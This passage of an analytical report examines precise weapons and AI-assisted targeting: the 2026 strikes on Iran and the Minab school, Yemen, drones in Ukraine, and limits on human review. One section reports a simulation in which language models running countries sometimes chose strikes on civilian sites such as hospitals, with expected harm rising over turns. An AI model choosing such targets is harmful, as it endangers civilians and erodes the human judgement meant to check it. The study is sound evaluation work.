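The ratio depends even more on the number of military dead. Hengaw counted over five times as many as HRANA. HRANA believes its own military figure is far too low, because it relies on government information and mostly covers senior officers and people killed in cities. Iran has an obvious reason to hide its losses. If Hengaw is right about the military dead and the Health Ministry is right about the civilians, civilians made up 26 percent of the total. Even if Hengaw's military count were double the true number, civilians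 would still be a minority. Most of the dead were therefore likely military, although the ratio of military to civilian dead was probably closer to three to one than six to one.

Iran Prism also heavily discounts Iranian official figures and cites the school deaths in Minab as confirmation. State media reported 168 deaths at the school, but more than three weeks later Hengaw had identified only 58 victims. Airwars has since established the names of 157, so the official figure was at most 7 percent too high. Most of the gap between the state media and Hengaw counts existed because Hengaw had not finished identifying the dead.

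### Deaths per target

A fair ratio of civilian deaths to targets has to include Israel's targets as well as the 13,000 American ones, because Israel caused some of the deaths. The two countries seldom said which of them had carried out a particular strike, and they used many of the same munitions, so Human Rights Activists in Iran could not reliably attribute each death to one or the other.

Israel had hit 3,400 targets by 11 March and continued bombing after that, so the two countries together hit at least 16,400 by the end. Using HRANA's count, there were at most 104 civilian deaths per thousand targets. The closest comparison is the 12-day war of June 2025, when Israel did most of the bombing and HRANA counted 436 civilian deaths.

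| | June 2025 | February–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 900 | at least 16,400 | at least × 18 |
| Civilian deaths (HRANA) | 436 | 1,701 | × 3.9 |
| Deaths per 1,000 targets | 484 | at most 104 | at most × 0.21 |

These figures closely fit the critics' arithmetic. Harm per target fell by more than three-quarters, but the number of targets grew so much that total civilian deaths nearly quadrupled. Counting all the unclassified dead as civilians in both wars would not change the pattern. But critics would need to prove that the lower harm per target caused the larger war, and the figures do not show this.

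The death rate may also have fallen less than it appears. Armed forces decide what counts as a target, and may list a base as one target in one war and as 20 buildings in the next. The internet shutdown also hid deaths. NIAC reports that damage to homes and other civilian buildings was about 15 times as great as in June 2025, nearly matching the lowest estimate of the rise in targets. About 3.2 million people had left their homes, so some of the buildings were probably empty when bombs hit them, which would partly explain the lower death rate.

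Some days were also much deadlier than the average. On 9 March almost 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians, nearly as many as Airwars recorded in the whole American campaign in Yemen the year before. One Israeli strike that day, on a building in Tehran linked to the Basij militia, also destroyed three residential buildings and killed 40 to 50 people. The attackers seem to have hit the building they intended, so better target identification would not have saved the neighbours.

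### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrance. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and the school had an online presence. Girls and boys studied there in separate rooms, though news reports usually call it a girls' school.

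The American record of the site was out of date. The military's main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and flagged this in another digital tool that was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the school was still coded as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command.

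The targeting platform contained warnings that staff needed to reverify old intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. It is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies for Minab.

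Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of 28 February. Teachers in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor said that the strike on the Minab school came at about 10:45, though one father told the Washington Post that he was waiting outside at 11:20, before the first explosion. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession while 170 to 264 pupils were there. Video shows an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks.

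Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The local prosecutor's final count in April was 156, including 120 pupils, while some reports based on state media give 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars, which spent months checking names against public information, has the best-supported estimate. It identified 123 children and 34 adults and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The adults included 26 staff members and five parents who each also lost at least one child.

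Within a week, the military had evidence that it was responsible for the school strike. An officer from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April, but Central Command held on to it. One official told Cohen that the mistakes went back years and needed further study. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A few weeks earlier, President Trump had said that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was to blame. The Pentagon had still not released the report by 26 November, according to O'Connor. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what happened in less than a month.

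### Whether speed or old software was to blame

Nobody has publicly established whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI. Later press reports cited by O'Connor mention over-reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. American forces had made comparable mistakes before they used AI to select targets. In 2015, they struck a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people, according to Lawfare.

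Many critics conclude that speed removed the checks. Human Rights Activists in Iran and its partners argue that very rapid strikes leave less time to identify targets, estimate the harm around them and learn from earlier strikes. Three people who knew the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the campaign was so fast and large. The most direct support for the critics' view is the commanders' reported reason for bypassing the warnings.

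But the school was hit in the first hours of the war, on a date the attackers had chosen. If rechecking an old target takes an analyst four hours, fifty analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in ten working days. Commanders ran short of time because they wanted a long list ready by a fixed date. A shorter list or a later start would have left more time to check each target. Software that prepares targets quickly may encourage commanders to plan for longer lists, but there is no direct evidence that this happened here.

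Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson, that the military needed more software. An automatic check of old entries against public maps would probably have found the school. It might also have flagged a sports hall next to a Revolutionary Guards base in Lamerd, where a missile strike killed 21 people on the same day. It is not clear whether planners had misidentified the hall or the missile missed the base.

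An analyst had noticed the change at Minab in 2019, and software had warned that old intelligence needed checking. Either this information did not reach the commanders or it did not stop them. Commanders can easily dismiss a general warning about old data, especially if it applies to many targets. A message that a particular building had a playground and a school website would have been much harder to ignore. It would also have made an attack harder to defend legally, since the commanders would have known about the school. Better software could therefore have prevented the strike, provided that the rules blocked the target until somebody resolved the warning.

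The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its civilian-protection staff. A former official told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped one office from updating the no-strike list, which people there already knew was out of date.

Larry Lewis, who researches civilian casualties, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine makes the decision than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". After a serious mistake, the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant images and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab, and Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran avoid the same mistake.

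## Precise weapons in Yemen and Ukraine

The strike on the school at Minab was apparently a mistake, and better information could have prevented it. Accuracy may have a different effect when the attacker accepts civilian deaths or wants them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bombed Yemen for seven years with modern Western aircraft and guided bombs, and many of their bombs hit farms, markets and homes. In Ukraine, both armies have precise weapons, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars.

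### The Saudi-led air war in Yemen

In March 2015, a Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen that had seized the capital and much of the north and west. By the truce of April 2022, coalition raids had killed 8,983 civilians and injured 10,243, according to *Zooming In on the Yemen War* (Bales, Heinze and Mutschler 2023), which uses figures from the Yemen Data Project. The project counted 25,054 raids, 30 percent of them on civilian sites. A later essay by Bales and Mutschler puts that share at more than a third, with the targets of another 39 percent unknown. About half of the raids with a known target therefore hit a civilian site.

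The raids killed an average of 0.36 civilians each, close to the 0.39 per strike that Airwars recorded for American forces in Somalia before Maven. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a raid may involve several bombs and the Somali figure is a minimum. Even so, their similarity suggests that deaths per strike are a poor guide to an attacker's intentions. More than 2,000 raids hit farms, food supplies and drinking water. Bombing a well may kill nobody that day, and the count leaves out anyone who later died of hunger or disease.

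Bales and Mutschler (2025), in *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, argue that the coalition attacked civilians deliberately and that its members' political systems made this possible. Autocratic leaders control the press and do not face free elections, so killing foreign civilians carries little political risk for them at home. Bales and Mutschler describe the aim as making Houthi areas unliveable, so that people would leave and the movement would find fewer recruits.

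The main rival explanation is incompetence. Bales and colleagues accept that inexperienced pilots, faulty reconnaissance and poor target selection explain some of the raids, and write that the coalition often hit "the wrong targets in a precise way". But errors are unlikely to explain an average of more than five raids a week on food and water over seven years. American officials who tried to teach the Saudis to limit casualties also came to doubt the Saudi leaders' intentions. Devex reports that many in the Saudi military wanted to learn, but that the officials found much less will at the top of the government.

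The essay also notes that the raids on civilian sites were all in the Houthi-controlled west. This is weaker evidence of a deliberate policy, since a careless air force would also have bombed mainly where its enemy was.

### Whether outside scrutiny restrained the coalition

Foreign governments could perhaps restrain the coalition even if voters and courts could not. The essay compares civilian casualties with the number of raids from September 2017 to March 2022, and finds that attacks on civilians were less common under international scrutiny. They fell after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, which drew attention to Saudi conduct in Yemen, and rose after the UN Human Rights Council voted in October 2021 to disband its group of experts monitoring the war.

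Coalition bombing increased by 43 percent in the two months after the vote, according to the aid group IRC (2022), which used the Yemen Data Project's figures. According to Al-Monitor (2022), the Norwegian Refugee Council found that civilian casualties from all causes rose from 823 in the four months before monitoring ended to 1,535 in the four months after, and that those from air strikes increased 39-fold.

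The 39-fold increase started from a very low level. The later period had 1,535 casualties from all causes, so air strikes could have caused at most about 39 in the earlier period, and a few very deadly raids would be enough to produce such an increase. The coalition carried out 779 raids in the first three months of 2022, or 260 a month, still below its average of about 300 a month for the whole war.

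Other events could also explain both changes. In December 2018 the two sides signed the Stockholm Agreement, which halted a battle for the port city of Hodeidah. The conflict monitor ACLED says either this agreement or the pressure over Khashoggi might account for the fall in strikes on civilians. According to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni think tank, the outcry over the murder also led Washington and London to push Saudi Arabia into the talks. Scrutiny may therefore have saved civilians by stopping a battle, without making the coalition more careful about its targets.

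The number of raids could help distinguish between these explanations. If the coalition bombed as often as before but hit fewer civilian sites, it must have changed its choice of targets. But Bales and colleagues say in one passage that the number of raids stayed roughly level after the murder and in another that it fell.

Retaliation could explain only part of the later rise in bombing. Emirati air strikes increased sharply after the Houthis attacked the UAE with missiles and drones in January 2022, but bombing had already risen 43 percent before those attacks. The evidence covers only two episodes, but on balance it suggests that scrutiny had some effect.

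### The same air forces in Syria

Saudi and Emirati aircraft also took part in the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Syria, where they relied on American intelligence and followed American targeting rules. Bales and Mutschler report that the Saudi and Emirati strikes there focused more narrowly on military targets than in Yemen. They conclude that a democratic ally can restrain an autocratic air force as long as the air force depends on it.

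The comparison is useful because the same two countries fought in both wars, but it does not show whether they lacked the skill or the will to spare civilians in Yemen. In Syria, American intelligence would have corrected the mistakes of incompetent planners and also limited the choices of ruthless ones. The two governments also had less reason to punish civilians in Syria, where they were not trying to break a hostile movement on Saudi Arabia's border.

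Israel's bombing of Gaza is harder for the theory to explain because Israel holds free elections. Bales and Mutschler answer that the checks on its government have weakened and that the research project V-Dem no longer classes Israel as a liberal democracy. But the theory becomes difficult to disprove if any democracy that kills many civilians can be described as eroding. A simpler explanation is that elections protect foreign civilians only when voters object to their deaths, and few Israelis objected after 7 October 2023.

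A state's wealth may also matter more than its political system in whether it chooses to fight from the air. Political scientists writing for Good Authority found that democracies were no more likely than autocracies to fight with air power alone, but that rich states were more likely to use air strikes. This fits the argument that states use more of a kind of force when they can afford it.

The Houthis were much poorer, but they acquired precise weapons with Iranian help. In July 2018 they began launching drones at Saudi and Emirati oil facilities and airports, partly to make the intervention more expensive. They also fired missiles and artillery into crowded Yemeni neighbourhoods. By 2023 the Gulf states were looking for a way out of the war. The Saudi air force stopped bombing for four years after the truce, but resumed in July 2026 and was carrying out daily raids by 5 September, according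 to the Yemen Data Project. The Houthis' ability to strike back may have encouraged the long pause, but it did not prevent a second air war.

### Short-range drones and civilians in Ukraine

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers it into a target, which can be as small as one person. Short-range drones, most of them probably of this kind, killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, or about 80 casualties a month. In July 2026 they killed 111 civilians and injured 710, the highest monthly toll the UN had recorded.

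The table gives UN figures for all the main weapons. The July figures come from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, and the October figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

| Weapon | July 2026, killed | July 2026, injured | October 2026, killed | October 2026, injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 183 | 967 | 177 | 1,108 |
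| Short-range drones | 111 | 710 | 68 | 380 |
| Bombs from aircraft, mostly guided | 105 | 753 | 92 | 331 |
| All weapons, including artillery and mines | 437 | 2,610 | 372 | 1,981 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 2,957 civilians died and 17,218 were injured, 63 percent more casualties than in the same months of 2025. Weapons that can be guided to a target caused more than 90 percent of the October casualties. If cheap drones were mainly replacing cruder weapons and sparing civilians, casualties should have fallen, unless the fighting had also become much heavier.

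Some of the attacks were deliberate. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* reports that UN monitors documented cases in which drone operators targeted civilians who were driving private cars, cycling or walking outdoors. FPV pilots can usually see the person they are about to hit on a screen, unlike an artillery crew, which may kill a cyclist while aiming at something else. A pilot can still mistake a family's car for an army vehicle, so the casualty figures alone do not show how many attacks were intentional.

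Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of the short-range drone casualties up to April 2025, or 334 deaths and 2,353 injuries, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries were presumably in Russian-occupied areas, where the true number is probably higher because UN monitors have no access.

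The danger also keeps people from leaving, because anyone escaping a village near the front must drive along roads within range of the drones. Ambulances and aid workers face the same risk.

A local ceasefire shows how much civilian harm depends on orders. In July, weapons of all kinds killed 34 civilians and injured 424 in Kherson, a city on the front line. In October, they killed six and injured 105 in the area. The UN mission suggests that a temporary ceasefire around nearby Oleshky partly explains the fall. Although both armies still had their drones during the ceasefire, the monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the Kherson region. Mines continued to cause some casualties.

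Precise weapons can also harm civilians without hitting them. Bales and Mutschler describe a Russian cruise missile that destroys a power substation in Mykolaiv and leaves the surrounding flats standing, but without heat, light or water. Russia intensified such attacks in October 2026, and Ukrainian authorities had to ration electricity across the country. Ukraine also attacked electricity infrastructure in occupied territory.

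### What AI does in the drones

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones made up 95 percent of battlefield strikes by September 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most of the growth in drone use does not require AI. The parts became cheap because manufacturers had spent decades making cameras, satellite navigation receivers and processors for phones. Davis calculates that a satellite navigation receiver costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980.

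Davis describes three uses of AI in low-cost Ukrainian drones. Image recognition helps crews spot enemy vehicles in the video. Tracking software keeps the vehicle in view as it moves. Terminal guidance steers the drone over the last stretch once the pilot has chosen the target, so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Developers train the software on footage from earlier flights, and one Ukrainian developer spoke of giving it two million hours of video, or 228 years' worth.

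Most of the analysis runs on a computer on the ground, because a small drone has little power to spare. Davis estimates that a powerful data-centre chip and a spare battery would add about 1.5 kilograms to the drone and run for roughly ten seconds. Simple tracking needs a far smaller chip, so this limit applies mainly to larger models.

Davis's figures also allow a rough comparison of the effects of low prices and AI. One American Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones. If one drone in ten hits, the same money buys 13 hits. If terminal guidance raised the success rate to three in ten (an invented figure), it would buy 39. In this example, the low price multiplies the number of hits by 13, and AI then triples it.

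In Ukraine, AI that finds targets probably adds less than terminal guidance, which reduces the number of drones that miss. A senior Ukrainian defence official said in June 2026 that four million drones a year were far too few for the targets the army was finding (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). An army with more targets than drones gains few strikes from software that finds even more targets. In Gaza, by contrast, officers had bombs available but were short of names of people to target.

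AI could either reduce or increase the harm to civilians. Software that recognises military vehicles might help a pilot avoid hitting a family car. But it cannot tell who is inside a civilian vehicle, and if the drone has lost its radio link, the pilot can no longer call off the attack after noticing a child. The deliberate attacks on cyclists and drivers did not need AI, since a person with a camera and a cheap drone could carry them out.

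### What cheap precision did to the cost of force

In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier the defence official had spoken of four million, so the two may have been counting different things. The same week as Zelensky's statement, *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) described the loss of a helicopter that cost 47,500 times as much as the drone that destroyed it.

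This looks like a very large rebound effect, with the number of strikes growing as each became cheaper, but an arms race would also raise the number. *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine now shoots down 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on such drones and similar weapons in 2027. At that rate Russia must launch about 222 drones for every 100 that get through, so it would need more than twice as many to do the same damage as before, even if the price had not changed.

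Ukraine is expanding its own long-range attacks. It makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russian authorities reported 59 people killed and 402 injured inside Russia in October, but the UN mission has mostly been unable to verify these figures.

The critics assume that precise weapons reduce what an attacker spends and risks by using force. In Ukraine, they have lowered the price of a single strike but increased the losses an offensive involves. Drones now monitor the ground for many kilometres on both sides of the front, and troops or tanks that gather for an assault attract attacks before they reach the enemy. Davis cites reports that FPV drones account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. Drone crews are also at risk because they work from trenches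 and buildings near the front, so this is far from the riskless war that worried Kahn.

Cheap drones therefore helped a smaller country resist an invasion. Without them, Ukraine would have depended more on artillery shells, which it could not make or buy in comparable numbers. A count of strikes does not distinguish a Ukrainian drone that stops a tank from a Russian drone that chases a cyclist, although the first may protect people living behind the front. The critics' case is stronger against long-range attacks, because heavy losses on the ground do not make it harder to strike a distant city. Those attacks caused 55 percent of Ukraine's civilian casualties in October.

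## Whether human checks keep up with faster target selection

An armed force that wants to spare civilians relies on people to notice when its software has proposed the wrong target. Critics argue that faster target selection weakens this check, so an attacker carries out more strikes and also gets a larger share of them wrong. Human review cannot catch deliberate attacks on civilians, such as those by Russian drone pilots, because they are not mistakes.

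### Time per target

The average review time is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. The table assumes a team of 20 working 12 hours a day. The first two rates match American strikes in Yemen in 2025 and at the start of the 2026 war on Iran. The third is the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

| Targets a day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for two hours per target |
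|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 hours | 4 |
| 500 | 29 minutes | 84 |
| 12,000 | 72 seconds | 2,000 |

The team size is invented, and planners had prepared many of the Iranian targets before the war, so they had more time per target than the daily rate suggests. The number of reviewers may also have grown. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that use of its AI systems had expanded fourfold, to over 50,000 people on Maven. He also said the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but gave no error rate.

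CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, and Drew Cukor's recollection that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data offers some support. At that rate, a target that took ten hours would have received only 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, each analyst could handle 33 times as many targets and still spend 18 minutes on each. But the Army's comparison of 20 people with a cell of 2,000 implies a hundredfold gain in output per person, which would leave six minutes per target. Automating the gathering may also remove some checking, since an analyst who collects the sources by hand may notice that two of them disagree.

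Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on AI targeting, reported that in one early exercise, decisions that had taken up to five hours took one hour and accuracy rose, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The corps was bombing practice targets, so the result does not show how well reviewers would spot civilians in a war.

Critics argue that faster target selection leads to more mistaken strikes because there are more proposals and because reviewers have less time to check each one. Suppose one in ten of the software's proposals is wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones. At 20 proposals a day, a wrong target gets through about every two and a half days. At 500 a day, ten get through every day with equally careful review. If the reviewers hurry and catch only half, 25 get through. The larger number of proposals multiplies the mistakes by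 25. Hurried review multiplies them by another 2.5, and only this second increase makes the average strike more likely to be wrong.

### Testing automation bias on cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how future officers respond to advice from AI. They surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

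Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer, though in some rounds they got no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

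The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, estimated share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, share of all AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

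The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The description made almost no difference to the public's answers.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. This figure probably overstates the problem because it seems to include people who kept an answer the AI agreed with. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds in which participants had AI advice. The researchers acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

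People can also die when operators wrongly distrust a system. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

It is unclear whether training explains the cadets' better results, and the researchers say they cannot prove that it does. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task, while the public did little better than guessing during practice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would make the error. Something else about West Point may matter, such as how it selects students or its general military training. A little training might even backfire, since an earlier survey found the most over-reliance among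 people with a little knowledge of AI. That survey covered 9,000 adults, and the researchers drew their public sample from it.

The experiment also cannot show whether working faster causes more errors, because the main analysis leaves out the harder rounds and does not compare time limits. The cadets did not review hundreds of targets in a row, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas analysts using targeting software often see its suggestion first. Seeing it first probably makes it harder to form an independent view, so analysts in the field may rely on the software more than the cadets did.

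Evidence from serving officers is thinner. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of US cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow and a 2025 experiment in the US military by Lushenko. They report that some military groups trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how commanders should use and oversee it. These studies measured attitudes, which may not predict how a tired officer handles the two-hundredth target of a shift. Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza would be more direct evidence, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the software's use reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

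More accurate software can make people check less. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation errors with a program that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If better software cut the wrong proposals in the earlier example from 50 to 25 a day, but reviewers came to trust it and caught only 40 percent of them, 15 wrong targets would get through each day instead of 10.

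### Language models in simulated wars

A reviewer's task also depends on what the software proposes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts to see which targets three general-purpose language models would choose. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" sites such as power stations and bridges, which may be lawful targets if they serve the military.

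Drinkall assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, the average from three real attacks on similar places. A strike on a bridge counted as five deaths and a strike on a hospital as 210.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
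| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes selected places labelled as civilian for attack, and the expected harm of their strikes grew as the conflict went on. Military staff may refine a plan with a model over many exchanges. If the expected harm rises slowly, each suggestion can look like a small change from the last.

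However, the models chose civilian targets much less often than they would have by chance. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation. Picking at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes, compared with fewer than four for the worst model. Drinkall did not give people the same task, so it is unclear whether the models did better or worse than officers would have.

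Drinkall presents the results as a way to compare models rather than a prediction of real behaviour. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the casualty figures ignored population density, warnings and time of day. The models were public ones without military training, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The tested models also ran whole countries, and no human approved individual strikes.

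The benchmark also does not test for misidentification, which seems to cause most accidental strikes. The list labelled hospitals as hospitals, so the models did not have to identify them. A model that always refused to bomb anything labelled a hospital would get a perfect score on this measure, but could still propose bombing a hospital that a database had labelled as a barracks.

### Turning proportionality into a number

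Legal scholars such as Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo worry that commanders will passively accept AI output instead of actively making decisions. One form of this concern is about proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage. No formula can settle that judgement because the two have no common unit. Software can only work with quantities it can calculate, and critics fear that commanders will begin to treat the calculated part of the judgement as the whole.

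During the Vietnam War, American officials used a computerised rating system to measure the South Vietnamese government's control of each village. Some of the ratings were subjective or manipulated, and the totals gave commanders a false picture of progress.

A limit on civilian deaths can distort judgement through anchoring, the tendency to judge things by the first number one sees. Suppose a strike needs a general's approval only if the estimate exceeds 15 deaths, and the software predicts 14. The strike looks acceptable, although 14 deaths may be far too many for the target's value. Waiting an hour might reduce the estimate to two. The law requires attackers to take such precautions where feasible, but the limit gives nobody a reason to look for them when the estimate is already below it.

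These limits do not define what is legal. The limit for Iraq in 2003 was 30 deaths, and Drinkall cites a reported limit of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. The law had not changed in between. The estimates also cover only part of the harm the law recognises, which includes injuries and damage to homes and other civilian property.

There is a good case for keeping the numbers. A commander who must write down an estimate has to consider civilians at least briefly, and investigators can later compare the estimate with the actual toll. Without an estimate, a commander can more easily claim afterwards that 14 deaths seemed reasonable. The scholars' argument is plausible, since anchoring is well established in other settings, but experimental evidence would make it stronger. Researchers could show officers the same proposed strike with and without a limit, then compare how many approve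 it and how many look for a safer option.

### Harm across a whole campaign

Commanders judge proportionality one attack at a time. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap when software makes very large numbers of attacks possible. If a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, then 1,000 such strikes in a day could kill 10,000 people without anyone having to decide whether that total was excessive. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

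The war on Iran killed far fewer people per target, but the proportionality test did not require anyone to weigh the total civilian death toll, which HRANA put at roughly 1,700.

Adding up separate estimates can also miss harm that several strikes cause in combination. Suppose four substations power a city's water pumps, and any one of them can keep the pumps running. A planner who assesses each strike alone may assume the other three substations will survive and predict no loss of water each time, but if all four strikes go ahead, the city has no water. A fast campaign makes this mistake more likely, because different teams may approve the strikes on the same day, before anyone has updated the estimates.

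The law requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians throughout a campaign, as well as when they approve a single strike. But this duty does not cap total civilian deaths, and it is hard to tell when a campaign has breached it. A daily limit on how many civilians all strikes combined may endanger, like the one Israel adopted and dropped within two days in October 2023, would require someone to keep a running total, though commanders might treat it as an allowance.

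### Software that slows decisions down

Defenders of AI reply that software can also make reviews more careful. For example, Palantir's civilian-harm check requires operators to search for protected buildings near a target. A program could record who approved each strike, what evidence they opened and how long they spent on it. Such records would help investigators because, according to Hehir, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The program could also hold back a target until a reviewer had written down an independent judgement, as the cadets did before they saw any advice.

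Software could also test the reviewers by occasionally showing them a false target, as airport security systems do with fake images of weapons. If reviewers caught 90 percent of the false targets at 20 proposals a day but only 60 percent at 500, commanders would know that 500 was too many. The test would directly measure how the pace of proposals affects reviewers' ability to catch false targets, which neither the cadet experiment nor the Army's exercises have done.

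A second reviewer would help too. If each reviewer independently catches 80 percent of the wrong proposals, together they catch 96 percent. But it doubles the staff time, and the benefit shrinks if both reviewers trust the same mistaken label. Stanley told Congress that AI agents now give personnel real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Such an agent could add another check, but it might also make officers feel that the legal question had already been dealt with.

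The main difficulty is that these checks use up some of the time armed forces bought the software to save. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine of a "tension" between AI's speed and the need to assess thoroughly who is near a target. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered. This is a fair criticism of claims that AI already protects civilians, but a weaker objection to mandatory checks. Such checks could change that pattern if commanders could not bypass them the way they reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike.

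In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee had already proposed extending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, called the proposal a "big change", since it would apply rules written for weapons to software that helps people choose targets.

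## Whether cheap force brings more and longer wars, and who bears the losses

People who check targets can stop a mistaken strike, but they do not decide whether their country goes to war or how long it fights. Critics of precise weapons believe that leaders make those decisions more lightly when they expect few of their own people to die. Political scientists have tested part of this claim by asking people about hypothetical attacks.

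### Public support for drone strikes

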